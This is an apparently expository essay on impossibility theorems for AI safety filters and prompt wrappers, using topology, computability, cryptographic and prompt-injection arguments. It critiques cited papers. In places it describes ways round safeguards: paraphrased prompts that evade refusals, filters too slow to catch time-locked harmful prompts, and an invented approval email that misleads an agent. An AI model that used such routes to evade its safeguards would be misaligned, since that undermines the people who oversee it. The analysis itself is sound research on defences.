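3. Since r(w₁) is on the edge, one of its coordinates is 0. It isn't the first, which is the largest, so it is coordinate k, where k is 2 or 3.
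4. Since r(wₖ) is on the edge, at most two of its coordinates are positive. They add up to 1, so the largest, coordinate k, is at least 1/2. The points r(w₁) and r(wₖ) therefore differ by at least 1/2 in coordinate k.

If r were a continuous retraction of the whole triangle, a fine enough subdivision would make these differences smaller than 1/2 for all neighbours. So no such retraction exists, and Brouwer's theorem follows.

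Ivanov also describes a direct route from Sperner's lemma to Brouwer's theorem. It labels each vertex w with a number i for which f lowers coordinate i. *Around Sperner's lemma* (2014) points out that f moves the points of a sufficiently small, fully labelled triangle only a little. Getting an exact fixed point requires letting the triangles shrink to a point, and that point has to exist. On the rational numbers from 0 to 1, the function f(x) = 1/(1 + x) is continuous but has no fixed point, because the only candidate, (√5 − 1)/2, is irrational. *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma* (2025) therefore argues that the two results are not logically equivalent.

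A discontinuous function from a ball to itself still has an approximate fixed point if its jumps are small. In 1961 Victor Klee proved that if the jumps are at most ε, the function moves some point by little more than ε. *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions* (2025) divides this bound by a constant that depends only on the dimension, and proves that the new bound is the best possible.

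### The prison on a grid

Suppose a continuous wrapper D leaves the edge of town unchanged and never outputs the prison's coordinates. We could then push every output straight away from the prison until it reached the edge of town. The combined map would be a retraction of the square onto its edge, and no such retraction exists. The same argument works for every other point inside the town, so the outputs of D cover the whole town. By continuity, the requests whose outputs score above 0.9 form a nonempty open set, so D fails on more than a single point. The theorem about strictly unsafe prompts in *The Defense Trilemma* requires a score that rises steeply in directions the wrapper hardly uses, but this argument doesn't need that condition because the safe region has a hole.

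Real requests have finitely many digits, so they form a grid. Cut each square of the grid into two triangles along a diagonal, and call two grid points neighbours if they are corners of the same triangle. Let D be any function that sends grid points to places in town and leaves grid points on the edge unchanged. Let δ be the largest distance between the outputs of two neighbours. Then D sends some grid point to within δ/√3 of the prison.

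1. Extend D to each triangle by linear interpolation, as with simplicial maps. The extended map is continuous and leaves the whole edge of town unchanged.
2. The extended map therefore covers the town, including the prison. So the prison lies in the triangle formed by the outputs of three neighbouring grid points.
3. If none of these outputs is the prison itself, the lines from the prison to the three outputs form three angles that add up to 360°, so one of them is at least 120°. If both outputs at that angle were more than δ/√3 from the prison, they would be more than δ apart by the law of cosines. So at least one of them is within δ/√3.

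For δ = 0.2, some request leads to a photograph of a place within 0.2/√3 ≈ 0.12 km of the prison. This output scores at least 0.88.

A complete wrapper keeps every output more than 0.5 km from the prison, so δ must be greater than 0.5·√3, or about 0.87 km. On a grid with points 10 metres apart, some pair of requests for places at most about 14 metres apart must lead to photographs of places more than 860 metres apart. Making the grid ten times finer brings the requested places closer together, but the photographed places must still be more than 860 metres apart.

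The threshold argument gives no such result. If the town were a single street, a wrapper could send every unsafe request to the last safe grid point and never jump by more than one grid step, and that step shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer. The hole prevents the jump from shrinking to zero, as it did for two voters on a cycle of preferences.

Relaxing utility preservation doesn't help much either. Suppose a continuous wrapper may move each request on the edge by up to 900 metres. The prison is at least 1 km from the edge, so the straight line from one of these requests to its output never passes through the prison. As the request travels once around the edge, the output therefore makes one net turn around the prison. If the request then travels around smaller and smaller squares until it stands still, the output ends up making no turns. As in the proof of Chichilnisky's theorem, the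 number of turns cannot change gradually, so the wrapper must send some request along the way to the prison. In the trilemma, by contrast, any tolerance in the scores of safe prompts made a complete wrapper possible.

The grid result also applies to token strings, without any topology on them. Suppose we can assign two numbers to every prompt a wrapper might output, and every prompt whose numbers lie within a distance ρ of some centre is unsafe. Suppose we also choose prompts whose numbers form a grid around that centre, with safe prompts along the edge. A complete, utility-preserving wrapper must then map at least one pair of neighbours on this grid to outputs whose numbers are more than √3·ρ apart. The same proof works because it uses only the numbers assigned to the outputs.

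The assumption is strong, though, because every prompt near the centre has to be unsafe whatever else it contains. The theorem also doesn't limit how many tokens the wrapper changes. If each digit is one token, replacing "0.1" with "0.9" moves a request by 800 metres with a single edit.

With more than two features, the forced jump is slightly smaller. If safe prompts surround a ball of radius 0.5 in n dimensions, a complete wrapper must jump by at least 0.5·√(2 + 2/n). This is 0.82 in three dimensions and stays above 0.70 in any number of dimensions. Lester Dubins and Gideon Schwarz proved the underlying theorem in 1981. As *The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between spheres* (2021) states it, any function from a ball to its surface that sends opposite points of the surface to opposite points must jump by an angle of at least arccos(−1/n), which is 120° in the plane. *Quantifying discontinuity*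 (Adams, Frick and colleagues, 2025) uses similar methods to measure how discontinuous a function must be if it maps a space into too few dimensions without sending two points to the same place.

### Accepting the jump

A designer can let the wrapper jump. *The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between spheres* describes a map that divides a hemisphere into three sectors and sends each to one corner of an equilateral triangle. In the town, the designer can similarly place three lookouts at equal distances from each other, just outside the 500-metre circle, and send every unsafe request to the nearest one. On a fine grid, the largest jump is barely more than 0.87 km, so the bound is exact.

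A cruder wrapper that sends all unsafe requests to a single lookout jumps by about 1 km at most. The largest jump of the least abrupt complete wrapper is only about 13% smaller. For this town, the theorem therefore gives a designer little reason to prefer gradual rewriting to sending every unsafe request to the same lookout.

Such a wrapper treats similar requests near the threshold inconsistently, as the filter with a jump on the interval does, but it doesn't reveal the prison.

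Small changes to a prompt can change whether a language model refuses it. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested reworded versions, with the same meaning, of prompts that two GPT-4-series models had refused. The models still refused in over 94% of more than 3,200 runs, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one variant that a model didn't refuse. Variants of requests for ransomware notes often got through, while no variant of a request for working malware did. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that models also refuse inconsistently across paraphrases of harmless prompts. Both studies concern the models' own refusals rather than a wrapper's, but they make it hard to argue that a filter has to be continuous because the system behind it is.

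### Filling the hole with refusals

Suppose the chatbot can also blur its photographs by any amount, up to a blank picture. When a request is r km from the prison, with r < 0.5, the wrapper chooses the place 0.5 km from the prison in the same direction. It applies a blur of 1 − 2r, so the photograph is blank at the prison and sharp at r = 0.5. Near the prison, a small change in the request can still move the chosen place to the opposite side of the circle, but the output barely changes because both photographs are almost blank. This wrapper is continuous, and none of its outputs scores above τ.

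In topological terms, the blur adds a cone over the safe region. Each point of the cone is a safe place paired with a degree of blur, and all completely blurred photographs count as one point. The cone is contractible because we can blur all the photographs simultaneously until they are blank. The trilemma still holds, but only through the mild failure at a score of exactly τ.

This follows from a more general criterion. Suppose the prompts form a Euclidean space, a score of τ counts as safe, and the safe region consists of finitely many pieces such as segments, triangles and tetrahedra. Then a continuous wrapper with only safe outputs can leave all safe prompts unchanged exactly when the safe region is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. If such a wrapper exists, the region is contractible because shrinking the whole space to a safe point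 and applying the wrapper at every stage shrinks the region in this way. Contractibility is also Chichilnisky and Heal's criterion for aggregation rules, and total indifference filled the hole in the finite preference spaces just as the blank picture does here.

A single, all-or-nothing refusal does not fill the hole in the safe region. If the message "no photograph available" is at a fixed distance from every photograph, a wrapper has to jump to reach it. The jump may be acceptable, but then the wrapper avoids the impossibility result by being discontinuous.

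A text wrapper can produce degrees of refusal by rewriting prompts. It could ask the model for a full answer to a related harmless question, then for a shorter and vaguer answer, and finally for a polite refusal. This wrapper turns prompts into prompts, so it has the form that Bhatt and colleagues study. The prompts that ask for vaguer answers are also in the prompt space, so a region that looks like a ring when we plot only two features of prompts may have no hole in the full space.

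However, the wrapper has to weaken a safe answer rather than the dangerous one, because degrees of refusal are useful only if every degree is safe. A half-blurred photograph of the prison may still show where the guards stand, while one of a park is harmless. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* calls partial compliance, the response between refusing and complying, a "critical and under-measured failure mode".

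### Do real safe regions have holes?

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model's safe region has a hole. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, where a decision region is the set of inputs that receive the same label.

Much of this research concerns only whether decision regions are connected. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) searched for paths between images with the same label, bending a path back whenever it left the region, and usually found them. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, networks whose layers are never wider than the input have only connected regions. A ring is connected but has a hole, so neither result rules out holes. A survey, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), shows a small classifier with a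 region that has a hole.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and trying to fill it with a surface of images that all keep that label. Where a point on the surface had the wrong label, their program moved it back into the region. They filled all 6,000 loops they tested, 1,000 in each of six classifiers. To check that the method could fail, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It left the loop around the hole unfilled when the hole's radius was at least their resolution of half a grey level per pixel, but it missed holes of half that size or less.

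This is good evidence that loops in these regions can shrink, but it is little evidence about unsafe prompts that safe ones surround. A region can have no hole while its surroundings have one, as the 500-metre disc around the prison does. In three or more dimensions, loops do not detect such a hole, because a loop can slip around a ball. Detecting it would require trying to fill a sphere, or a higher-dimensional version of one. Swaminathan and Akgün note that high dimension alone doesn't make all loops shrinkable. If the unsafe inputs form a line in three-dimensional space, or a plane in four dimensions, a loop around them cannot shrink. For prompts, this would mean that two features make a request dangerous regardless of its language, length, politeness or any other feature.

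For language models, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, drew maps that might contain holes. They sorted prompts by indirectness and authority, as in the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and recorded the highest harm score they found in each cell of a 25-by-25 grid. For the model GPT-OSS-20B, they describe concentric "bullseye" patterns, with safe and unsafe cells mixed together. But they filled only 227 of the 625 cells, which means many apparent rings could have gaps. An unsafe cell may also contain safe prompts, because its score comes from the worst prompt found there. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that the two-dimensional map loses information. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) applies topological methods to language models, but to the shape of their internal activations, not to the set of safe prompts.

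Munshi and colleagues nevertheless call the unsafe regions "topologically invariant" under continuous defenses. Their argument uses the bound τ − L·K·d(x,z) from the trilemma, with the distance to the nearest safe prompt in place of d(x,z), rather than a hole. They report that three defenses for Llama-3-8B never violated this bound. But they estimate that L is 6.75 and K is at least 13.14, and neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart, so the bound is at most about −3 for any unsafe cell and no defense could have violated it.

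## Impossibility results that use no notion of closeness

Bhatt and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for finite sets of prompts that uses neither distance nor topology. They include it to answer the objection that their impossibility result might be an artifact of the continuous model. Instead of continuity, the theorem uses injectivity, meaning that the wrapper never turns two different prompts into the same one. It states that if a finite set contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no wrapper on it can be all of utility-preserving, complete and injective.

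To prove this, let u be an unsafe prompt. If D is complete, D(u) is safe. Since D leaves safe prompts unchanged, D(D(u)) = D(u). So u and D(u) are two different prompts with the same output, and D is not injective. The same argument shows that an injective, utility-preserving wrapper maps every unsafe prompt to an unsafe prompt.

On a finite set, the impossibility result follows from the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more letters than pigeonholes, some pigeonhole gets at least two letters. A complete wrapper sends every prompt to a safe prompt, and there are fewer safe prompts than prompts overall, so it must send two different prompts to the same output. This version doesn't require the wrapper to preserve utility.

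On an infinite set, however, a wrapper can be both complete and injective. Suppose prompts can have any length and the model always obeys the words "Decline the following request:". Then a wrapper that puts these words in front of every prompt is complete and injective. But the proof by Bhatt and colleagues shows that no complete and injective wrapper can be utility-preserving, even on an infinite set.

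### What merging prompts costs

Suppose there are 100 prompts, 90 of them safe. A complete, utility-preserving wrapper leaves the 90 safe prompts unchanged, so each of the ten unsafe prompts must share its output with a safe one. The wrapper could send them to ten different safe prompts, which gives ten pairs with matching outputs, or send them all to the same safe prompt, which gives one group of eleven.

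If all 100 prompts are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. With ten pairs, the wrapper destroys one bit in 20% of cases, or 0.2 bits on average. With the group of eleven, it destroys log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits in 11% of cases, or about 0.4 bits on average.

Bhatt and colleagues describe this loss as how a complete wrapper works and "not a failure of the defense". They conclude that any audit or attack detection must happen before the rewriting, because the model receives the same input whether the original prompt was safe or an attack. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, since the operator can keep a copy of the original, but the conclusion is a little too strong. In the group of eleven, ten of the originals are unsafe, so anyone who sees the shared output can guess that the original was unsafe and be right 91% of the time. If the wrapper sends all unsafe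 prompts to a safe prompt that users almost never type, that guess is almost certain to be right.

Injectivity, like proximity preservation, prevents a filter from doing its job, which here means mapping unsafe prompts to the same outputs as safe ones. For example, the school's wrapper replaces the question about the neighbour's lock with one that other pupils may sincerely ask. If the wrapper were injective, the rewritten question would still identify the original request, but the model doesn't need that information because it is supposed to answer a different question.

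The theorem also does not answer the objection that the impossibility is an artifact of continuity, because it assumes injectivity instead, and neither property implies the other. For example, the wrapper min(x, τ) on the interval is continuous but sends all unsafe prompts to τ, so it is not injective. Every retraction onto a smaller set merges points, so requiring injectivity immediately excludes all the maps that took some work to exclude in the continuous theorem.

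### Programs that refer to themselves

Brouwer's theorem derives fixed points from the shape of a disc, but another family of impossibility theorems derives them from self-reference. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every computable way of rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly like its rewritten version.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden operation. Suppose the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict and is always right. We can turn each program p into one that runs the gatekeeper on p, performs the forbidden operation if the gatekeeper approves p, and otherwise does nothing. By Kleene's theorem, some program q behaves the same as its own transformed version. So q performs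 the forbidden operation exactly when the gatekeeper approves q, which means the gatekeeper is wrong about q.

This is a diagonal argument, like Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing visible lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program m, we can build a new program that runs m silently and then behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when m stops, so a program that could decide the property could also decide whether m stops. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

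Pérez-Acle adds that running a program for long enough exposes any violation of a prohibition, but no system of checkable evidence can certify every safe program and no unsafe ones. For every sound system whose checking procedure is n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that it cannot certify. That program searches for evidence of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. Because the system is sound, no such evidence exists, and the program never performs the operation.

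These theorems are about programs, so they do not apply directly to prompts. A chatbot that writes at most a fixed number of tokens, for example, always stops. But if an AI agent will run any program that a prompt contains, for as long as it takes, then a filter can decide whether a prompt is safe only by deciding whether the program ever performs the forbidden operation. No filter can do this for all prompts.

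### An incompleteness theorem for guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) aims to prove such a limit for prompts themselves. The argument adapts Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It assumes that prompts can have any length and that a policy blocks infinitely many of them. A checker accepts or rejects proposed proofs, and it accepts only proofs of true statements. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, let T(x) be the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

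1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So T(x) is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Consider a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of some T(x) that the checker accepts, and then outputs x. Since n appears only once in its code, its length is a constant plus about log₂ n bits.
3. If n is large, this program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt x, T(x) would be false, although the checker had accepted a proof of it. So the search never succeeds, and the checker accepts no proof of any T(x).

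The unprovable statements are about how far one can compress a prompt, not whether it is harmful, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. Suppose a policy blocks exactly the prompts that contain the word "lock". It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies and the checker cannot prove T(x) for some of them, but a simple text search still catches every prompt that contains the word.

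Vassilev also states a version for models with a finite context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, but the proof of this version has a further problem. When n is large enough, T(x) is false for every prompt that fits in the window, because a program can contain the prompt and print it. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because the checker accepts no proof of T(x), but a checker should reject false statements. For smaller n, the contradiction arises only if the search program, which includes the checker, is shorter than n bits. A checker that contains a list of all true statements of this kind about the finitely many prompts is too long for the argument to work.

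### What a maximum prompt length changes

The list is an example of a general way to avoid undecidability. Any yes-or-no question about finitely many inputs is decidable, because some finite table contains the right answers. Undecidability therefore requires infinitely many inputs, and the boundary theorem requires uncountably many. A maximum prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, so neither kind of theorem applies.

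If a model also has a maximum response length, one can compute the table of every prompt's score by going through all the responses, provided somebody can judge each one. There are finitely many prompts, each with finitely many possible responses, and the model determines each response's probability.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that finite hardware does not help in verifying alignment. It cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in some finite structure. But the theorem sets no limit on the size of these structures. For any one size, an algorithm can check all the structures, just as it can try all the prompts that fit in a given context window.

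Checking every prompt is infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ⁿ prompts of n tokens. At a billion prompts per second, checking all prompts of three tokens takes about 35 hours, and checking all prompts of four tokens takes about 200 years. If each word is one token, "How do I pick my neighbour's lock" has seven tokens, and checking all prompts of that length would take almost two million times the age of the universe. For a context window of a million tokens, the number of prompts has about 4.7 million digits. Vassilev likewise says that there are not enough resources on Earth to go through all the strings in a real context window.

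These numbers rule out enumeration as a way to check prompts, but not other methods. Searching a prompt of a million tokens for the word "lock" takes a fraction of a second. A proof that no practical filter works therefore has to show that every correct method is slow.

Pérez-Acle proves such a bound for programs. Suppose a program may run for at most T steps, so that the gatekeeper can always find the right verdict by running it. A program can still run the gatekeeper on its own code and do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, provided the gatekeeper finishes early enough. A gatekeeper that is right about every program and every time limit must therefore take roughly T steps on some programs. In the worst case, reading the code is no faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation.

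Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle found that only 1.6% of 2.2 million randomly generated programs were unsafe, and that running each program for 128 steps exposed every one known to be unsafe. The proof also requires the program to have enough computing time to run the gatekeeper. For prompts, the equivalent assumption is that the model can do more computation than its filter.

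### Filters that compute less than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of time to solve, even with many computers. In the best-known design, the solver must square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a number N, but whoever made N by multiplying two primes knows a shortcut.

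They prove that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts whose prompts no such filter can tell from the harmless ones. Whether a prompt is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

The theorem is about filters that accept or reject prompts, but it also rules out fast perfect wrappers for such a model. A perfect wrapper, meaning one that is complete and preserves utility, changes a prompt exactly when the prompt is unsafe. Anyone with a fast perfect wrapper could therefore detect unsafe prompts by checking whether the wrapper changes them, and the theorem rules out fast detection. So for some models, perfect wrappers exist as functions, but none is fast enough to use. This holds for token strings and doesn't require similar prompts to receive similar treatment.

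Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that rewrite prompts. It assumes a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a text, that survives all the edits the filter may make, so it doesn't cover a wrapper that replaces a suspicious prompt completely. The argument about detection does cover such a wrapper.

The main limitation is that the theorem establishes the result for some models, not for every model. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them. That is a fair warning to anyone who buys a model from a developer they don't trust, but weak evidence about a model whose developer didn't want to hide anything. An operator can also give the filter as much computing time as the model, perhaps doubling the total. Ball and colleagues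 object that this raises the question of how to align the filter. Extra time doesn't help if the model shares a secret key with whoever writes the harmful prompts. The result then covers every filter whose running time is polynomial in the size of the input, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

These results compare running times as the puzzles or keys get longer. For a fixed prompt length, a table listing the verdict for every prompt would be a fast filter, but it would be too large to store.

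### Filters with a limited number of queries

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider filters that may query the model at most q times per prompt. They assume that safety training is support-preserving, meaning that it may make a response less likely but never impossible, and that the model gives harmful responses with positive probability to some of the prompts users send. By their proposition, for each q there is a positive harmful rate that no such filter can go below.

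The proposition is false as written. A filter that ignores the model and always returns the same refusal makes no queries and has a harmful rate of zero. The proposition becomes true if the filter has to return one of q independently drawn responses. If the model's response to a prompt is harmful with probability p, all q draws are harmful with probability p^q, which leaves the filter no safe response to return. For p = 0.1, this lower bound on the harmful rate is 10% with one query and 0.01% with four. A filter that recognises harm can therefore bring this rate arbitrarily close to zero with more queries, as long as p is below 1.

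Dutt and colleagues measured rates that fell much more slowly. They used a filter that picked the least risky response, and for the largest model in their main experiment, the harmful rate was 24% with one query, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. If every prompt had p = 0.24 and the filter recognised harm reliably, 16 queries would reduce the rate to about one in eight billion. So either some prompts almost always got harmful responses, or the filter often failed to recognise harm. The second explanation is plausible because the filter scored responses by keywords. Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to label the responses as harmful, and they caution that the measured rates are not definitive lower bounds.

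They also sketch a proof of a theorem closer to that of Ball and colleagues. If functions that are hard to reverse exist, then for some models no polynomial-time filter comes close to an ideal one that removes all harmful responses and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The comparison with an ideal filter excludes the filter that always refuses.

The bound p^q depends only on probabilities, so it holds for both discrete and continuous prompts. The assumption about training, however, depends on how the model chooses its tokens. Language models normally give every token a positive probability, so every response remains possible if the program samples from all tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, or discards the least likely ones, some responses become impossible. Dutt and colleagues exclude such cut-offs.

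### When the same text can be safe or unsafe

Even a filter with unlimited computing time can lack the information it needs. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) considers an AI agent that has to decide whether to act on a request, such as an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real but not if the sender invented it. If everything the agent can see or verify is the same in both cases, it can't tell whether to pay.

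Let p be the probability that the agent pays, which is the same in both cases because the agent has the same information. The agent wrongly pays with probability p when the approval is invented, and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p when it is real. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

This proof needs only two situations that look the same, so it works for both token strings and points on a line. It doesn't use topology or infinite sets, and it assumes no limit on computation.

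But the theorem doesn't show that such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that their existence depends on what the agent can verify and what an attacker can control. A digital signature or a call to the head of department would resolve the ambiguity here. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work more independently, because each verification method covers only some of the claims people can make. If every available method leaves at least one such pair, no choice of method avoids the trade-off.

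The theorem also does not determine how often the agent is wrong overall. Suppose 990 of 1,000 such emails are genuine. An agent that always pays makes ten mistakes, while one that never pays makes 990. Always paying is better unless a wrong payment does more than 99 times as much damage as a wrong refusal.

The same calculation explains Bhatt and colleagues' advice about audits. If a wrapper turns an unsafe prompt and a safe one into the same output, a detector that sees only that output flags both with the same probability. Its chance of missing the unsafe prompt and its chance of a false alarm on the safe one therefore add up to 1. The designer's wrapper merges these prompts, so the designer can keep a copy of the original to consult. In the refund case, the two situations look the same before any filter is applied, and no fuller record exists.

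The argument also challenges the Defense Trilemma's premise that the score f(x) depends only on the prompt. If the same email can be harmless on Monday and fraudulent on Tuesday, f can only be an average over the situations in which it might arrive. If 990 of every 1,000 such emails are genuine, that average may well be below the threshold. A wrapper can then meet the definition of completeness and still let all ten fraudulent ones through.
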